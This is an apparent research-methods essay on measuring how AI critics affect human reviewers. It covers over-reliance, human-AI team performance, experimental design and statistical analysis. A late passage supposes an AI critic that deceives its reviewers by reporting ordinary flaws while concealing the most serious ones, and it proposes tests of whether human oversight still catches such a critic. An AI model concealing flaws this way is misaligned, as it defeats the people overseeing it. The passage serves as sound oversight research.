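The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while an individual unaided reviewer judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore accepted the assistant's verdict on the other sentences and gave these 280 to people. They then looked for the kind of help that would most improve people's judgments on them.

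They split reviewers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Others saw the search results alone, the search results with the selected evidence, or combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw a debate consisting of two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong. The table shows the accuracy of three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

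| What reviewers saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The "about 45%" is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Reviewers who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Reporting only the last column would have shown a small, statistically insignificant benefit and hidden these two large effects.

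People who saw only the search results and evidence gained eight points when the AI was right and had no detectable loss when it was wrong. A loss is still possible, because a rough 95% interval for the difference between 64.0% and 61.5% runs from six points worse to ten points better, based on the standard errors the paper gives for similar comparisons. The overall gain of six points is also tentative (p = .023), because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none, and a simple correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about .006.

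The advantage of showing evidence alone also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that the rates in the table stayed the same while the AI's accuracy, p, changed. Showing the reasoning and verdicts would match showing evidence alone when

86p + 45(1 − p) = 79.3p + 64(1 − p),

which gives p of about 0.74. Above that, the reasoning and verdicts would produce more correct answers, even though people would still follow them into error. The rates would probably change on easier sentences, but the paper does report that some other kinds of help did better than evidence where the AI was more confident. The case for hiding the verdict is therefore strongest for items on which the AI is often wrong.

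Reviewers also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without the reasoning (p = .042). The researchers found no significant harm from showing the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict, but in at least one of these conditions the estimated harm was almost as large as when reviewers saw the verdict and confidence. The results don't support a firm rule about which extra piece of information causes over-reliance.

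Debate did no significant harm when the AI's usual verdict was wrong, but it didn't help when that verdict was right. Reviewers may have ignored the debate, since it gave them twice as much to read as any other kind of help. The model also had no training in arguing both sides.

Every kind of help made people take longer per sentence, so working faster doesn't explain the over-reliance. It also persisted when the researchers offered some reviewers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided people got 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong right, up from 61.4%, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than that.

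### What counts as wrong advice

The researchers sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, which they acknowledge is a crude test of its advice. An AI can quote a good source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer who reads the quotation and answers correctly counts as having resisted wrong advice, even though the evidence helped them. An AI can also reach the right verdict with an irrelevant quotation. The 64.0% may therefore include both people the evidence helped and people it misled.

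Independent experts could label each quotation and each step of the reasoning as sound or misleading. In studies of critiques, they could label each claim the same way, because a critique can point to the right paragraph but misdescribe the problem there.

Sorting by verdict also merges two kinds of mistake. A reviewer who agrees with the AI misses an error when the AI has called a false sentence accurate, and raises a false alarm when it has called a true sentence inaccurate. Only the false alarm resembles accepting a false critique, so researchers should report the two separately.

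### What practice did to the result

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, including many who had taken part before. They later ran another wave with reviewers who had even more practice. The table shows the accuracy over all 1,918 sentences when these reviewers' majority vote replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 hard ones.

| Who judged the hard sentences | Help | Accuracy overall |
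|---|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | | 87.7% |
| First-wave reviewers | None | 89.3% |
| Reviewers in the repeat, many of them practised | Evidence | 91.3% |
| Last-wave reviewers | None | 90.3% |
| Last-wave reviewers | Evidence | 90.5% |
| Last-wave reviewers | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Last-wave reviewers | All of these and confidence | 88.9% |

The paper's main claim for assistance is that it raised scores from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the people with evidence had more practice than those without it, and practice could account for much of the difference. Unaided individuals scored 67.3% on the hard sentences in the ten-group experiment and 74.1% in the last wave, a larger gain than the evidence had produced.

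In the last wave, where the conditions ran side by side, evidence added only 0.2 points, and its effect on the hard sentences was not statistically significant. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). The practised reviewers judged these sentences better than the AI did on average, so being drawn towards its verdict introduced more errors than it corrected.

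This doesn't refute the earlier finding that evidence helped less practised people. The last wave also had fewer votes per sentence, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the 91.3%.

All the routed totals may also be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off for its near-best result on these 1,918 sentences and didn't test it on a separate set. In the first wave, routing beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs, so its benefit doesn't depend on that exact number.

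### Making the critic wrong on purpose

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right requires no extra data once the ground truth is known. However, the items an AI gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. Unaided reviewers in the Google DeepMind study did ten points worse on them. Researchers who control the critiques can avoid this confound by showing some people an item with a correct critique and others the same item with a false one.

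Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, deliberately included misleading AI explanations in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. These explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A trial with only correct explanations would not have detected this harm.

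Planted false critiques need as much care as planted flaws. Someone has to confirm that each one is false, and it should resemble the mistakes that critics make. The easiest way to get them is to collect false claims from the critic's own output that experts have already rejected. The share of false critiques also matters, because if half of all critiques are false, reviewers will soon learn to distrust the critic, and the study will underestimate how readily people accept an occasional false claim from a good critic.

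Researchers can measure what people overlook by randomly choosing which known flaws the critic mentions. Suppose each item has six flaws and unassisted reviewers catch half of them. The critic mentions three, chosen separately for each reviewer. Assisted reviewers catch 95% of the mentioned flaws and 30% of the others, or 62.5% overall. The critic has raised the overall detection rate by 12.5 points but lowered the rate for unmentioned flaws from 50% to 30%. Because the selection is random, the unmentioned flaws are on average no harder to catch than the mentioned ones. Tufano and colleagues couldn't assume this about the flaws ChatGPT missed.

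Severity needs a different manipulation. Every reviewer sees the same true critique, but the critic's severity score varies at random. The pull of that score is then

(average rating after the high score − average rating after the low score) / (high score − low score).

Some reviewers might see the critic give a flaw 6 out of 7, while others see it give the same flaw 2. If their own ratings average 5.0 and 3.5, respectively, the pull is the 1.5-point difference between those averages divided by the 4-point difference between the critic's scores, or about 0.38. A pull of 0 means that reviewers ignored the critic's score, and 1 means that the whole difference carried over into their ratings.

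### Testing nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University vary the AI's performance from strong to misleading, in a method they call Joint Activity Testing. Morey's reason is that no algorithm is perfect, so a team "has to be able to cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm" (quoted in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*).

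*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes one such test. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated the emergencies from the other cases.

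Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the score is the difference between the average concern ratings for emergencies and for other patients. Suppose nurses working without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. Doing 60% better would widen the gap to 4.8, while doing 120% worse would change it to −0.6, meaning they were slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

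Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. These results are less encouraging than Google DeepMind's result with evidence. But the AI chose what was important enough to include in the notes, so they may have pointed to a conclusion almost as clearly as a prediction would.

The harm looks much larger than the benefit partly because the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so a misleading prediction could make a good judgement worse. The two figures also describe extremes, so they can't predict the average effect in a hospital, which depends on how often the algorithm is that wrong.

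The method is useful for studies of critics because it covers a range of quality. If researchers test people with a strong, a mediocre and a poor critic, they can estimate the effect of a critic whose quality lies in between. They can also see how bad a critic has to be before people would do better without it.

### Three measures of over-reliance

Researchers use the word "over-reliance" for quantities that differ greatly in size. Suppose the AI gives the wrong verdict on 100 items, and reviewers would judge 60 of these correctly by themselves. After seeing the verdicts, they keep 45 of their right answers and abandon 15. They had the other 40 wrong anyway and don't change them. Three common measures then give these results:

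| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Loss compared with working unaided | 60% − 45% | 15 points |
| Right answers abandoned | 15 / 60 | 25% |

Agreement with wrong advice is the easiest measure to calculate, but it includes 40 mistakes that the AI didn't cause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used this measure. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, they followed wrong suggestions 64% of the time. But people without AI picked the wrong ingredient in 51% of the same cases, and some of them would have chosen the one the AI suggested.

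The Google DeepMind researchers measured the loss compared with working unaided, which fits the definition of over-reliance more closely. This measure requires a group that judges the same items without help. It can also hide opposite changes, because a person who makes a mistake by following the AI cancels out another who is prompted to reconsider and corrects a mistake.

Under-reliance, or staying wrong although the AI was right, causes the same problem. Suppose the AI is right on 100 other items, and reviewers would get 65 of these right unaided and 79 right with its help. They still get 21% of all the items wrong, which is 60% (21 of 35) of those they would have got wrong alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* measures under-reliance as a share of all the items the AI got right, without comparing it to unaided performance, although it makes that comparison for over-reliance. It also counts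 people in the group that saw only evidence as under-relying on a verdict they never saw.

To count the answers that people abandoned or corrected, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing the advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to measure reliance on two scales, one for taking good advice and one for resisting bad advice.

### Asking for a judgement first

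The simplest way to learn what people think unaided is to ask them before showing the critique. Each reviewer's first answer then serves as their own baseline for that item, so differences in skill between groups no longer matter. Researchers can see who changed a right answer to a wrong one and who did the reverse, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates. Researchers should also have some people judge twice without any critique, because a second look alone changes some answers.

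The drawback of having people decide before they see the AI's advice is that it may change how they treat that advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick judgements to make people think. In the first design, participants decided and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The study analysed 199 people recruited online, each of whom tried two of the available designs.

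| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still performed far worse than they could alone. The 27% figure combines all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so the study doesn't show how much deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion contributes.

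The table also suggests that people who resisted more of the AI's bad advice rejected slightly more of its good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. To reach 56% overall, people who saw its suggestion immediately must have been right about 72% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing designs. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, and the difference may be due to chance.

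If deciding before seeing the AI's critique makes reviewers more independent, a study that asks everyone to decide first will underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the critique appears at once. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to three groups: one that works unaided, one that sees the critique immediately and one that records a judgement before seeing it. The difference between the last two groups' final answers is the effect of deciding first. The group that decides first will usually need more time, so a fair comparison must also account for the extra time.

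If a company plans to have staff review the work before they see the AI's critique, the study should test that initial review too. Tufano and colleagues recommend this arrangement for code review, though they didn't try it. It would keep the AI's comments from steering the reviewer's first search, but it couldn't shorten that search.

Reviewers may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten staff at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI assistant for code review. One opened with a summary and possible concerns. The other responded only when asked. The researchers chose this second design partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that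 flagged lines drew attention away from others. The participants generally preferred the version that opened with a summary, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers did not measure which version helped them find more problems.

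## Human-AI teams compared with people and AI working alone

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of flaws alone and 64% with the help of an AI critic, and the critic catches 60% by itself. The critic raises the reviewer's catch rate by 24 percentage points, which is a good reason to give reviewers the critic. But the reviewer and critic together catch only four percentage points more than the critic alone. This smaller gain is the relevant one for deciding whether to pay for a reviewer at all, because the critic could run without one.

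Researchers use "human augmentation" to mean that people do better with AI than without it. Complementarity, or synergy, also requires the team to do better than the AI alone, so a study needs an AI-alone baseline to test for it.

### What independent search would achieve

A person who catches a share h of flaws misses 1 − h, and a critic that catches a share a misses 1 − a. If they search independently and the team keeps every real flaw that either finds, a flaw escapes only when both miss it:

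share the team should catch = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a).

With h = 0.4 and a = 0.6, the team should catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 76% of flaws. The team in the example caught only 64%, which is what the formula gives if h falls to 0.1. At that rate, the person has almost stopped looking for flaws, yet the critic would seem successful in a study that reported only the 24-point gain over unassisted people.

A person adds less to a better critic. According to the formula, the team outperforms the critic alone by h(1 − a), so someone who catches 40% of flaws adds 16 points to a critic that catches 60%, but only 2 points to one that catches 95%. The same person would add about 12 points to the best AI system in Litvak's test, which caught 71 of 100 planted errors by itself.

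The benchmark is lower when the person and the critic tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose half of the flaws are easy for both the person and the critic, and the other half are hard for both.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person catches | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Critic catches | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| At least one catches | 97% | 37% | 67% |

The person and the critic are as good on average as before, but together they catch 67% instead of 76% because they tend to miss the same flaws. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues made the general point that the value of combining software testing methods depends on how good each method is and how much their successes and failures coincide. The team can also exceed the benchmark if the person is best at finding what the critic misses. With average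 rates of 40% and 60%, the combined rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Reviewers also lose flaws by rejecting correct critiques. If a reviewer accepts a share k of the correct critiques about flaws they hadn't found themselves, the team catches

h + (1 − h) × a × k.

With k = 0.8 and the original search rates, the team catches 69% of errors. If the person's own search rate has also fallen to 0.1, the team catches 53%, which is worse than the 60% the critic catches alone.

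### How often teams beat their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

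The 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI had helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member, but that comparison has a different bias. If both scores are noisy, picking the higher one tends to overstate the better member's true performance, which exaggerates the team's loss. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

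Teams did best when the person was better than the AI. They then beat both members, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over the person. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
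| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the AI helped people more with the hotel reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points). The hotel team didn't beat the AI alone because the AI started so far ahead of the people. In the meta-analysis too, teams improved more over people alone when the AI was better than the people. A team's failure to beat a strong AI therefore doesn't show that the assistance was badly designed.

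### Does this apply to finding flaws?

About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Only about 10% came from creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Compared with the human or AI working alone, whichever was better, teams performed an average of 0.27 standard deviations worse on decision tasks and 0.19 better on creation tasks. With only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, that gain could be due to chance (95% interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

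The meta-analysis applies fairly directly when a reviewer marks each item as flawed or sound, because that is a decision, but less directly when the reviewer lists flaws. Team members who disagree about a verdict have to settle on one and may discard the right one, whereas a list can include the flaws that each member found. This should make it easier for a team to catch more flaws than its better member, although the list will also include both members' false claims unless someone removes them.

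*AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, by Livaudais and Iourovitski, describes a 2024 trial of peer review with 100 manuscripts. Reviews by people with AI help scored higher than reviews by people or AI alone for all three AI systems tested. With GPT-4, for example, the combination scored 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 5, people alone 3.3 and GPT-4 alone 3.1. However, the scores measured overall quality, so a review could score higher because it was better written, without identifying more flaws. Both researchers work for the company that made one of the systems.

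*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms from the official human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals with criticisms from three AI models, each limited to five per paper. Forty-five scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The researchers then used another AI model to identify which criticisms matched, and corrected for its estimated error rate.

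A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human reviewer (26%). The three AI reviewers together raised 46%. The AI reviewers missed about 41% (95% interval 31% to 50%) of even the human criticisms that got top marks on all three measures. Of the AI criticisms, 26% did not appear in any human review, and experts judged 82% of those correct.

People and AI reviewers each had something to add. The limit of five criticisms may exaggerate the human contribution, because AI reviewers allowed more than five might have raised some of the points they missed. The people and the AI models also worked separately, so the study shows what a combined review could contain, but not whether a person who had read the AI's review would still have found the same problems.

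Kim and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers resembled one another. When they paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because a criticism with one match on a list of four matches 25% of the list, but only 11% of a list of nine. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2, which could roughly double the AI match rate relative to the human one. The rest of the gap suggests that a second AI critic would add less than its score alone would suggest.

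### Two people, pooled votes and merged lists

An assisted reviewer gets a second opinion, so researchers should also compare assisted reviewers with pairs of unassisted people. If each person independently catches 40% of flaws, two people will together catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, the same share that the assisted reviewer caught in the opening example. In that case, the critic helps no more than a second person would, though it may still be the better choice because it is probably much cheaper.

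Researchers can estimate this without recruiting pairs by combining the lists of any two unassisted reviewers who saw the same item, counting the flaws on at least one list, and averaging over all possible pairs. This method accounts for people missing the same flaws. With the easy and hard flaws in the table above, two people would catch 55% instead of 64%.

Researchers can pool reviewers' verdicts by majority vote. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, pooling an average of 5.5 unaided ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. A reviewer with AI assistance who scored 80% would clearly outperform single unaided reviewers but not the majority vote.

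Majority votes work badly for lists of flaws. If three people each have a 40% chance of catching a flaw, at least one will catch it 78% of the time, but at least two will do so only 35% of the time. Majority votes do remove most false claims. If each person has a 10% chance of making a particular false claim, at least one will make it 27% of the time, and at least two will make it only 3% of the time. Researchers should therefore report results both for flaws that anyone listed and for flaws that a majority listed.

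The most informative comparison is between what assisted reviewers find and a list that merges an unassisted person's findings with the critic's raw output, with neither having seen the other's. Suppose the merged list contains 67% of the flaws, but assisted reviewers catch only 60%. The merged figure already accounts for any tendency of the person and the critic to miss the same flaws, so the seven-point gap must come from what reviewers did after seeing the critiques. Either they searched less or they rejected correct critiques, and a record of which critiques they rejected will help to distinguish the two.

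Assisted reviewers may still be preferable, because merging the person's list with the critic's keeps every false claim from both. If the person and the critic independently raise false alarms on 10% and 25% of sound items, the merged list will contain a false alarm for 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 32.5% of those items.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to combine separate human and AI verdicts. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 points (95% interval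 3.73 to 5.27).

The procedure worked because people are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and a person initially disagreed, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people given the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

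However, this comparison is also unequal, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with AI advice worked alone. Some of the 4.45 points may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements separate. A fairer test would give the people with AI advice a colleague for the same share of cases.

### Several reviewers with the same AI report

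An AI critic can help each reviewer but do little for the group. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, uses a theoretical model to study a journal that shares an AI assessment with its reviewers. If two reviewers see the same assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate related parts of the manuscript and miss the problems it missed. The second review then gives the editor less new information. Gans concludes that it can be better to give the assessment to only one reviewer.

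The earlier figures show how this can happen. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of flaws alone, but their own search catches only 10% once they have the critic's report. The critic catches 60%, and reviewers accept all of its correct critiques.

| Who gets the report | Calculation | Flaws caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 | 64% |
| Both reviewers | 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 68% |
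| One reviewer | 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 78% |

A pair of reviewers scores ten points higher when only one of them sees the AI's report than when both do. A study of individuals would miss this, and its results would favor giving everyone the report, because the report raises each reviewer's score from 40% to 64%. The pair's advantage arises because reviewers search less hard when they have the report. If they searched just as hard with it, the pair would catch 86% of errors whether one or both of them had it. Giving the report to both does have a benefit if reviewers often reject correct critiques, because the second may accept what the first rejected.

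Shared errors can do more harm than shared omissions. An editor who reads the same complaint in two reviews will probably take the second as confirmation, but the agreement is much weaker evidence if both reviewers got the complaint from the same AI report. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which summarises another model of peer review, warns that relying too heavily on one assessment makes reviewers' judgements more alike. Reviewers' attention may also narrow. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from AI reviews covered fewer different lines of code between them.

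Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the AI assessment and compare how much reviewers disagree. This is practical because it doesn't require knowing the true quality of any manuscript. But reviewers may disagree less either because the assessment corrected their mistakes or because it led them all to make the same mistake. A study with planted flaws and false critiques can distinguish these possibilities by counting the real flaws each pair of reviewers catches and the false claims both reviewers make.

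The model also includes two problems for any group that is supposed to work without AI. Some reviewers may already be using AI tools privately, so the "unassisted" group would be partly assisted. An AI report that arrives only after people have submitted their reviews can also change what they investigate, if they know in advance which issues it will cover. Researchers who plan to merge human and AI findings should therefore avoid telling the human reviewers what the AI will check.

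### Better models without better teams

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, describes a trial at Yale in which stronger models did not lead to better work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or interpreting a statistical test, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experts graded their work out of 7 and also graded answers the models had produced alone.

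On tasks that needed no outside tools, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The assisted grade stayed at about 4.35 regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. The grades of models working alone rose from about 3.5 for the weaker ones to more than 6 for the best. People using AI therefore scored nearly a point higher than the weaker models alone, but more than one and a half points lower than the best. Without the AI-alone grades, the trial would have shown only that every model helped people by roughly the same amount.

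The trial doesn't quite establish Merali's conclusion that people improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse. The AI-only answers came from separate runs, so a participant using the best model may never have had a draft worth 6 points. Participants used a chat interface and may have asked for help with only part of the task. They also earned a fixed fee plus a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, which gave them a reason to finish quickly and little reason to aim for a 6. Each year of model progress reduced the time they took by about 8%, so people may have used better models to finish sooner rather than to produce better work.

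None of these tasks involved looking for flaws in someone else's work. A person can easily make a good report worse by rewriting it, but adding a real flaw to a critic's list improves the list. The trial is still a warning for studies of critics, because it shows that a team's advantage over unassisted people can stay the same while the AI overtakes the team.

### When the team doesn't beat the AI

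If a human-AI team catches no more flaws than the AI critic alone, one conclusion is that the person is redundant. Reviewers cost money, slow the work down, and may reject correct critiques. On this view, employers should let the critic work alone and move people to tasks they do better than the critic. This argument becomes stronger as critics improve, and it is hard to answer if the person doesn't reduce false alarms either.

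People can reduce an AI critic's false alarms, as the assisted reviewers in the CriticGPT study did. Whether this justifies adding a reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the critic alone catches 60 flaws and raises 40 false alarms, while the team catches 56 flaws and raises 12 false alarms. The team misses four more flaws but raises 28 fewer false alarms. Before counting the reviewer's pay, the team is better if missing one flaw does less harm than raising seven false alarms.

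Another reason to keep a human reviewer is that people may not be able to trust the AI. An AI critic could do well on a study's items and later fail on unfamiliar ones, or it could deceive people by reporting ordinary flaws and concealing the most serious. The AI-alone score wouldn't reveal either problem. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is the appropriate measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when the AI's goals don't match human values. They also note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if including them lowers average accuracy.

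A reviewer who accepts everything an AI critic reports adds no protection against the critic's mistakes. Researchers who justify a human-AI team on safety grounds therefore need to test it with a critic that fails in the way they fear, for example by leaving out the worst flaw in each item. Suppose unaided people catch 40% of these flaws. If assisted reviewers catch 38%, they are a safeguard, even if the team does worse than the critic alone on ordinary items. If they catch 5%, the critic's assistance has removed most of the protection that human review provides.

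A system can also achieve complementarity without providing this protection. Google DeepMind's combination did so by sending people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, so they would not have noticed if the AI was confidently wrong or deliberately misleading. People could independently review a random sample of the other sentences to check whether the AI's confidence was still justified, though this would take up some of the time saved.

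## Assigning reviewers, choosing sample size and analysing results

If assisted reviewers catch 55% of flaws and unassisted reviewers catch 40%, the critic may have caused the difference, or the assisted group may have had better reviewers, easier items or more luck. Researchers can rule out the other explanations through how they assign people and items, how many people they recruit and how they analyse the results.

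Studies of AI-assisted error detection can follow the design of radiology studies of detection software, in which many people also judge many cases with and without help. A standard source is the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US medical regulator's guidance for companies testing software that marks suspicious areas of a scan.

### One condition or both

In a between-reviewer design, each person works in only one condition, so reviewers in the unassisted group never see a critique and cannot learn from the critic what to look for. For much the same reason, Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment used a separate pool of reviewers for each kind of help. However, reviewers differ in skill, so this design needs many of them for those differences to average out.

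In a within-reviewer design, each person works in both conditions and serves as their own comparison, so the study needs far fewer people. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, planned a comparison of two kinds of MRI scan. Eight readers would be enough if each judged both kinds of scan for 134 patients. If each reader judged only one kind, the study would need 20 readers for about the same number of patients.

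However, working with the critic may change how a person works without it. A reviewer who has seen the critic flag a mishandled refund may start checking refunds in every program. To stop practice and tiredness from favouring one condition, researchers counterbalance the order. They split the items into two sets and the reviewers into four groups:

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
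| 1 | Set A without critic | Set B with critic |
| 2 | Set B without critic | Set A with critic |
| 3 | Set A with critic | Set B without critic |
| 4 | Set B with critic | Set A without critic |

Each set now appears equally often in each condition and in each half. This cancels any practice effect that is the same in both orders, but not improvement that comes only from having used the critic. Suppose reviewers catch 55% of flaws with the critic and 40% without it, but 50% without it after they have used it. The unassisted average is then 45%, so the critic's measured benefit is 10 points instead of 15. Researchers can check for this by comparing the unassisted scores of reviewers who started with the critic and those who didn't. If the scores differ, researchers can still fairly compare the two groups' results from the first half of the session, though with half the data.

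### Why nobody should see an item twice

In the table above, each reviewer sees each item once. Readers in medical studies often judge the same scans in both conditions, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the scans. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, the gap was at least eight weeks.

A written argument or a program with a distinctive bug is probably easier to remember than one scan among hundreds. Someone who remembers the bug will catch it the second time, with or without the critic's help. The order of the sessions can also affect scores. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with computer marks, then read them again without the marks at least two weeks later. Memory could have raised their scores in the second session,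 and boredom could have lowered them. Because all three did the sessions in the same order, nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the marks.

Reviewers also see an item twice when they judge it unaided and then again with the critique. The FDA warns that the second reading gives reviewers extra time, and that they may hold back on the first because they know help is coming. It suggests randomly choosing some cases for each reviewer to judge only unaided, and not revealing which ones until the reviewer has answered.

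### A model with reviewers and items

If 40 reviewers each judge the same 20 items, they produce 800 judgements, but those judgements aren't independent. A careless reviewer may miss flaws in all 20 items, and all 40 reviewers may miss the same subtle bug. A test that treats every judgement as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence.

A mixed-effects logistic regression allows for both kinds of overlap. For flawed items, with p as the chance that a particular reviewer catches the flaw in a particular item, the model is

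log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × assisted + reviewer + item.

Here "assisted" is 1 with the critic and 0 without it. The fixed effect b is a single value that describes the critic's benefit. "Reviewer" and "item" are random effects. Each reviewer and each item has its own shift up or down, and the model assumes that these shifts follow bell curves centred on zero. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers treat a factor as random when its members are a sample from a larger population they want to draw conclusions about.

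The critic multiplies the odds of a catch by e^b. Raising the hit rate from 40% (odds of 0.67) to 55% (odds of 1.22) multiplies the odds by 1.83, so b is about 0.61. Since few people think in odds, researchers should also report the model's predicted hit rates. They can fit the same model to the sound items to study false alarms.

The formula assumes that the critic shifts the odds equally for every reviewer and item. That is unlikely, because a critic helps most with the flaws it mentions. Researchers can add "random slopes", which let the benefit vary by reviewer and by item.

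### What goes wrong when items are fixed

If the statistical model leaves out variation between items, its conclusions apply only to the items in the study. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary brain-imaging study. The data might show that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", but the researchers would want to claim that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. To support that claim, they would need an analysis that accounts for chance in which words they picked.

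In their simulations with moderate variation between items, accounting for that variation reduced the standardised effect (the effect divided by its uncertainty) by an average of 67% when 64 people saw 16 items, and by 17% when 16 people saw 64 items. Ignoring item variation therefore becomes a bigger mistake as more people are recruited, because the result looks more precise even though it is based on the same number of items.

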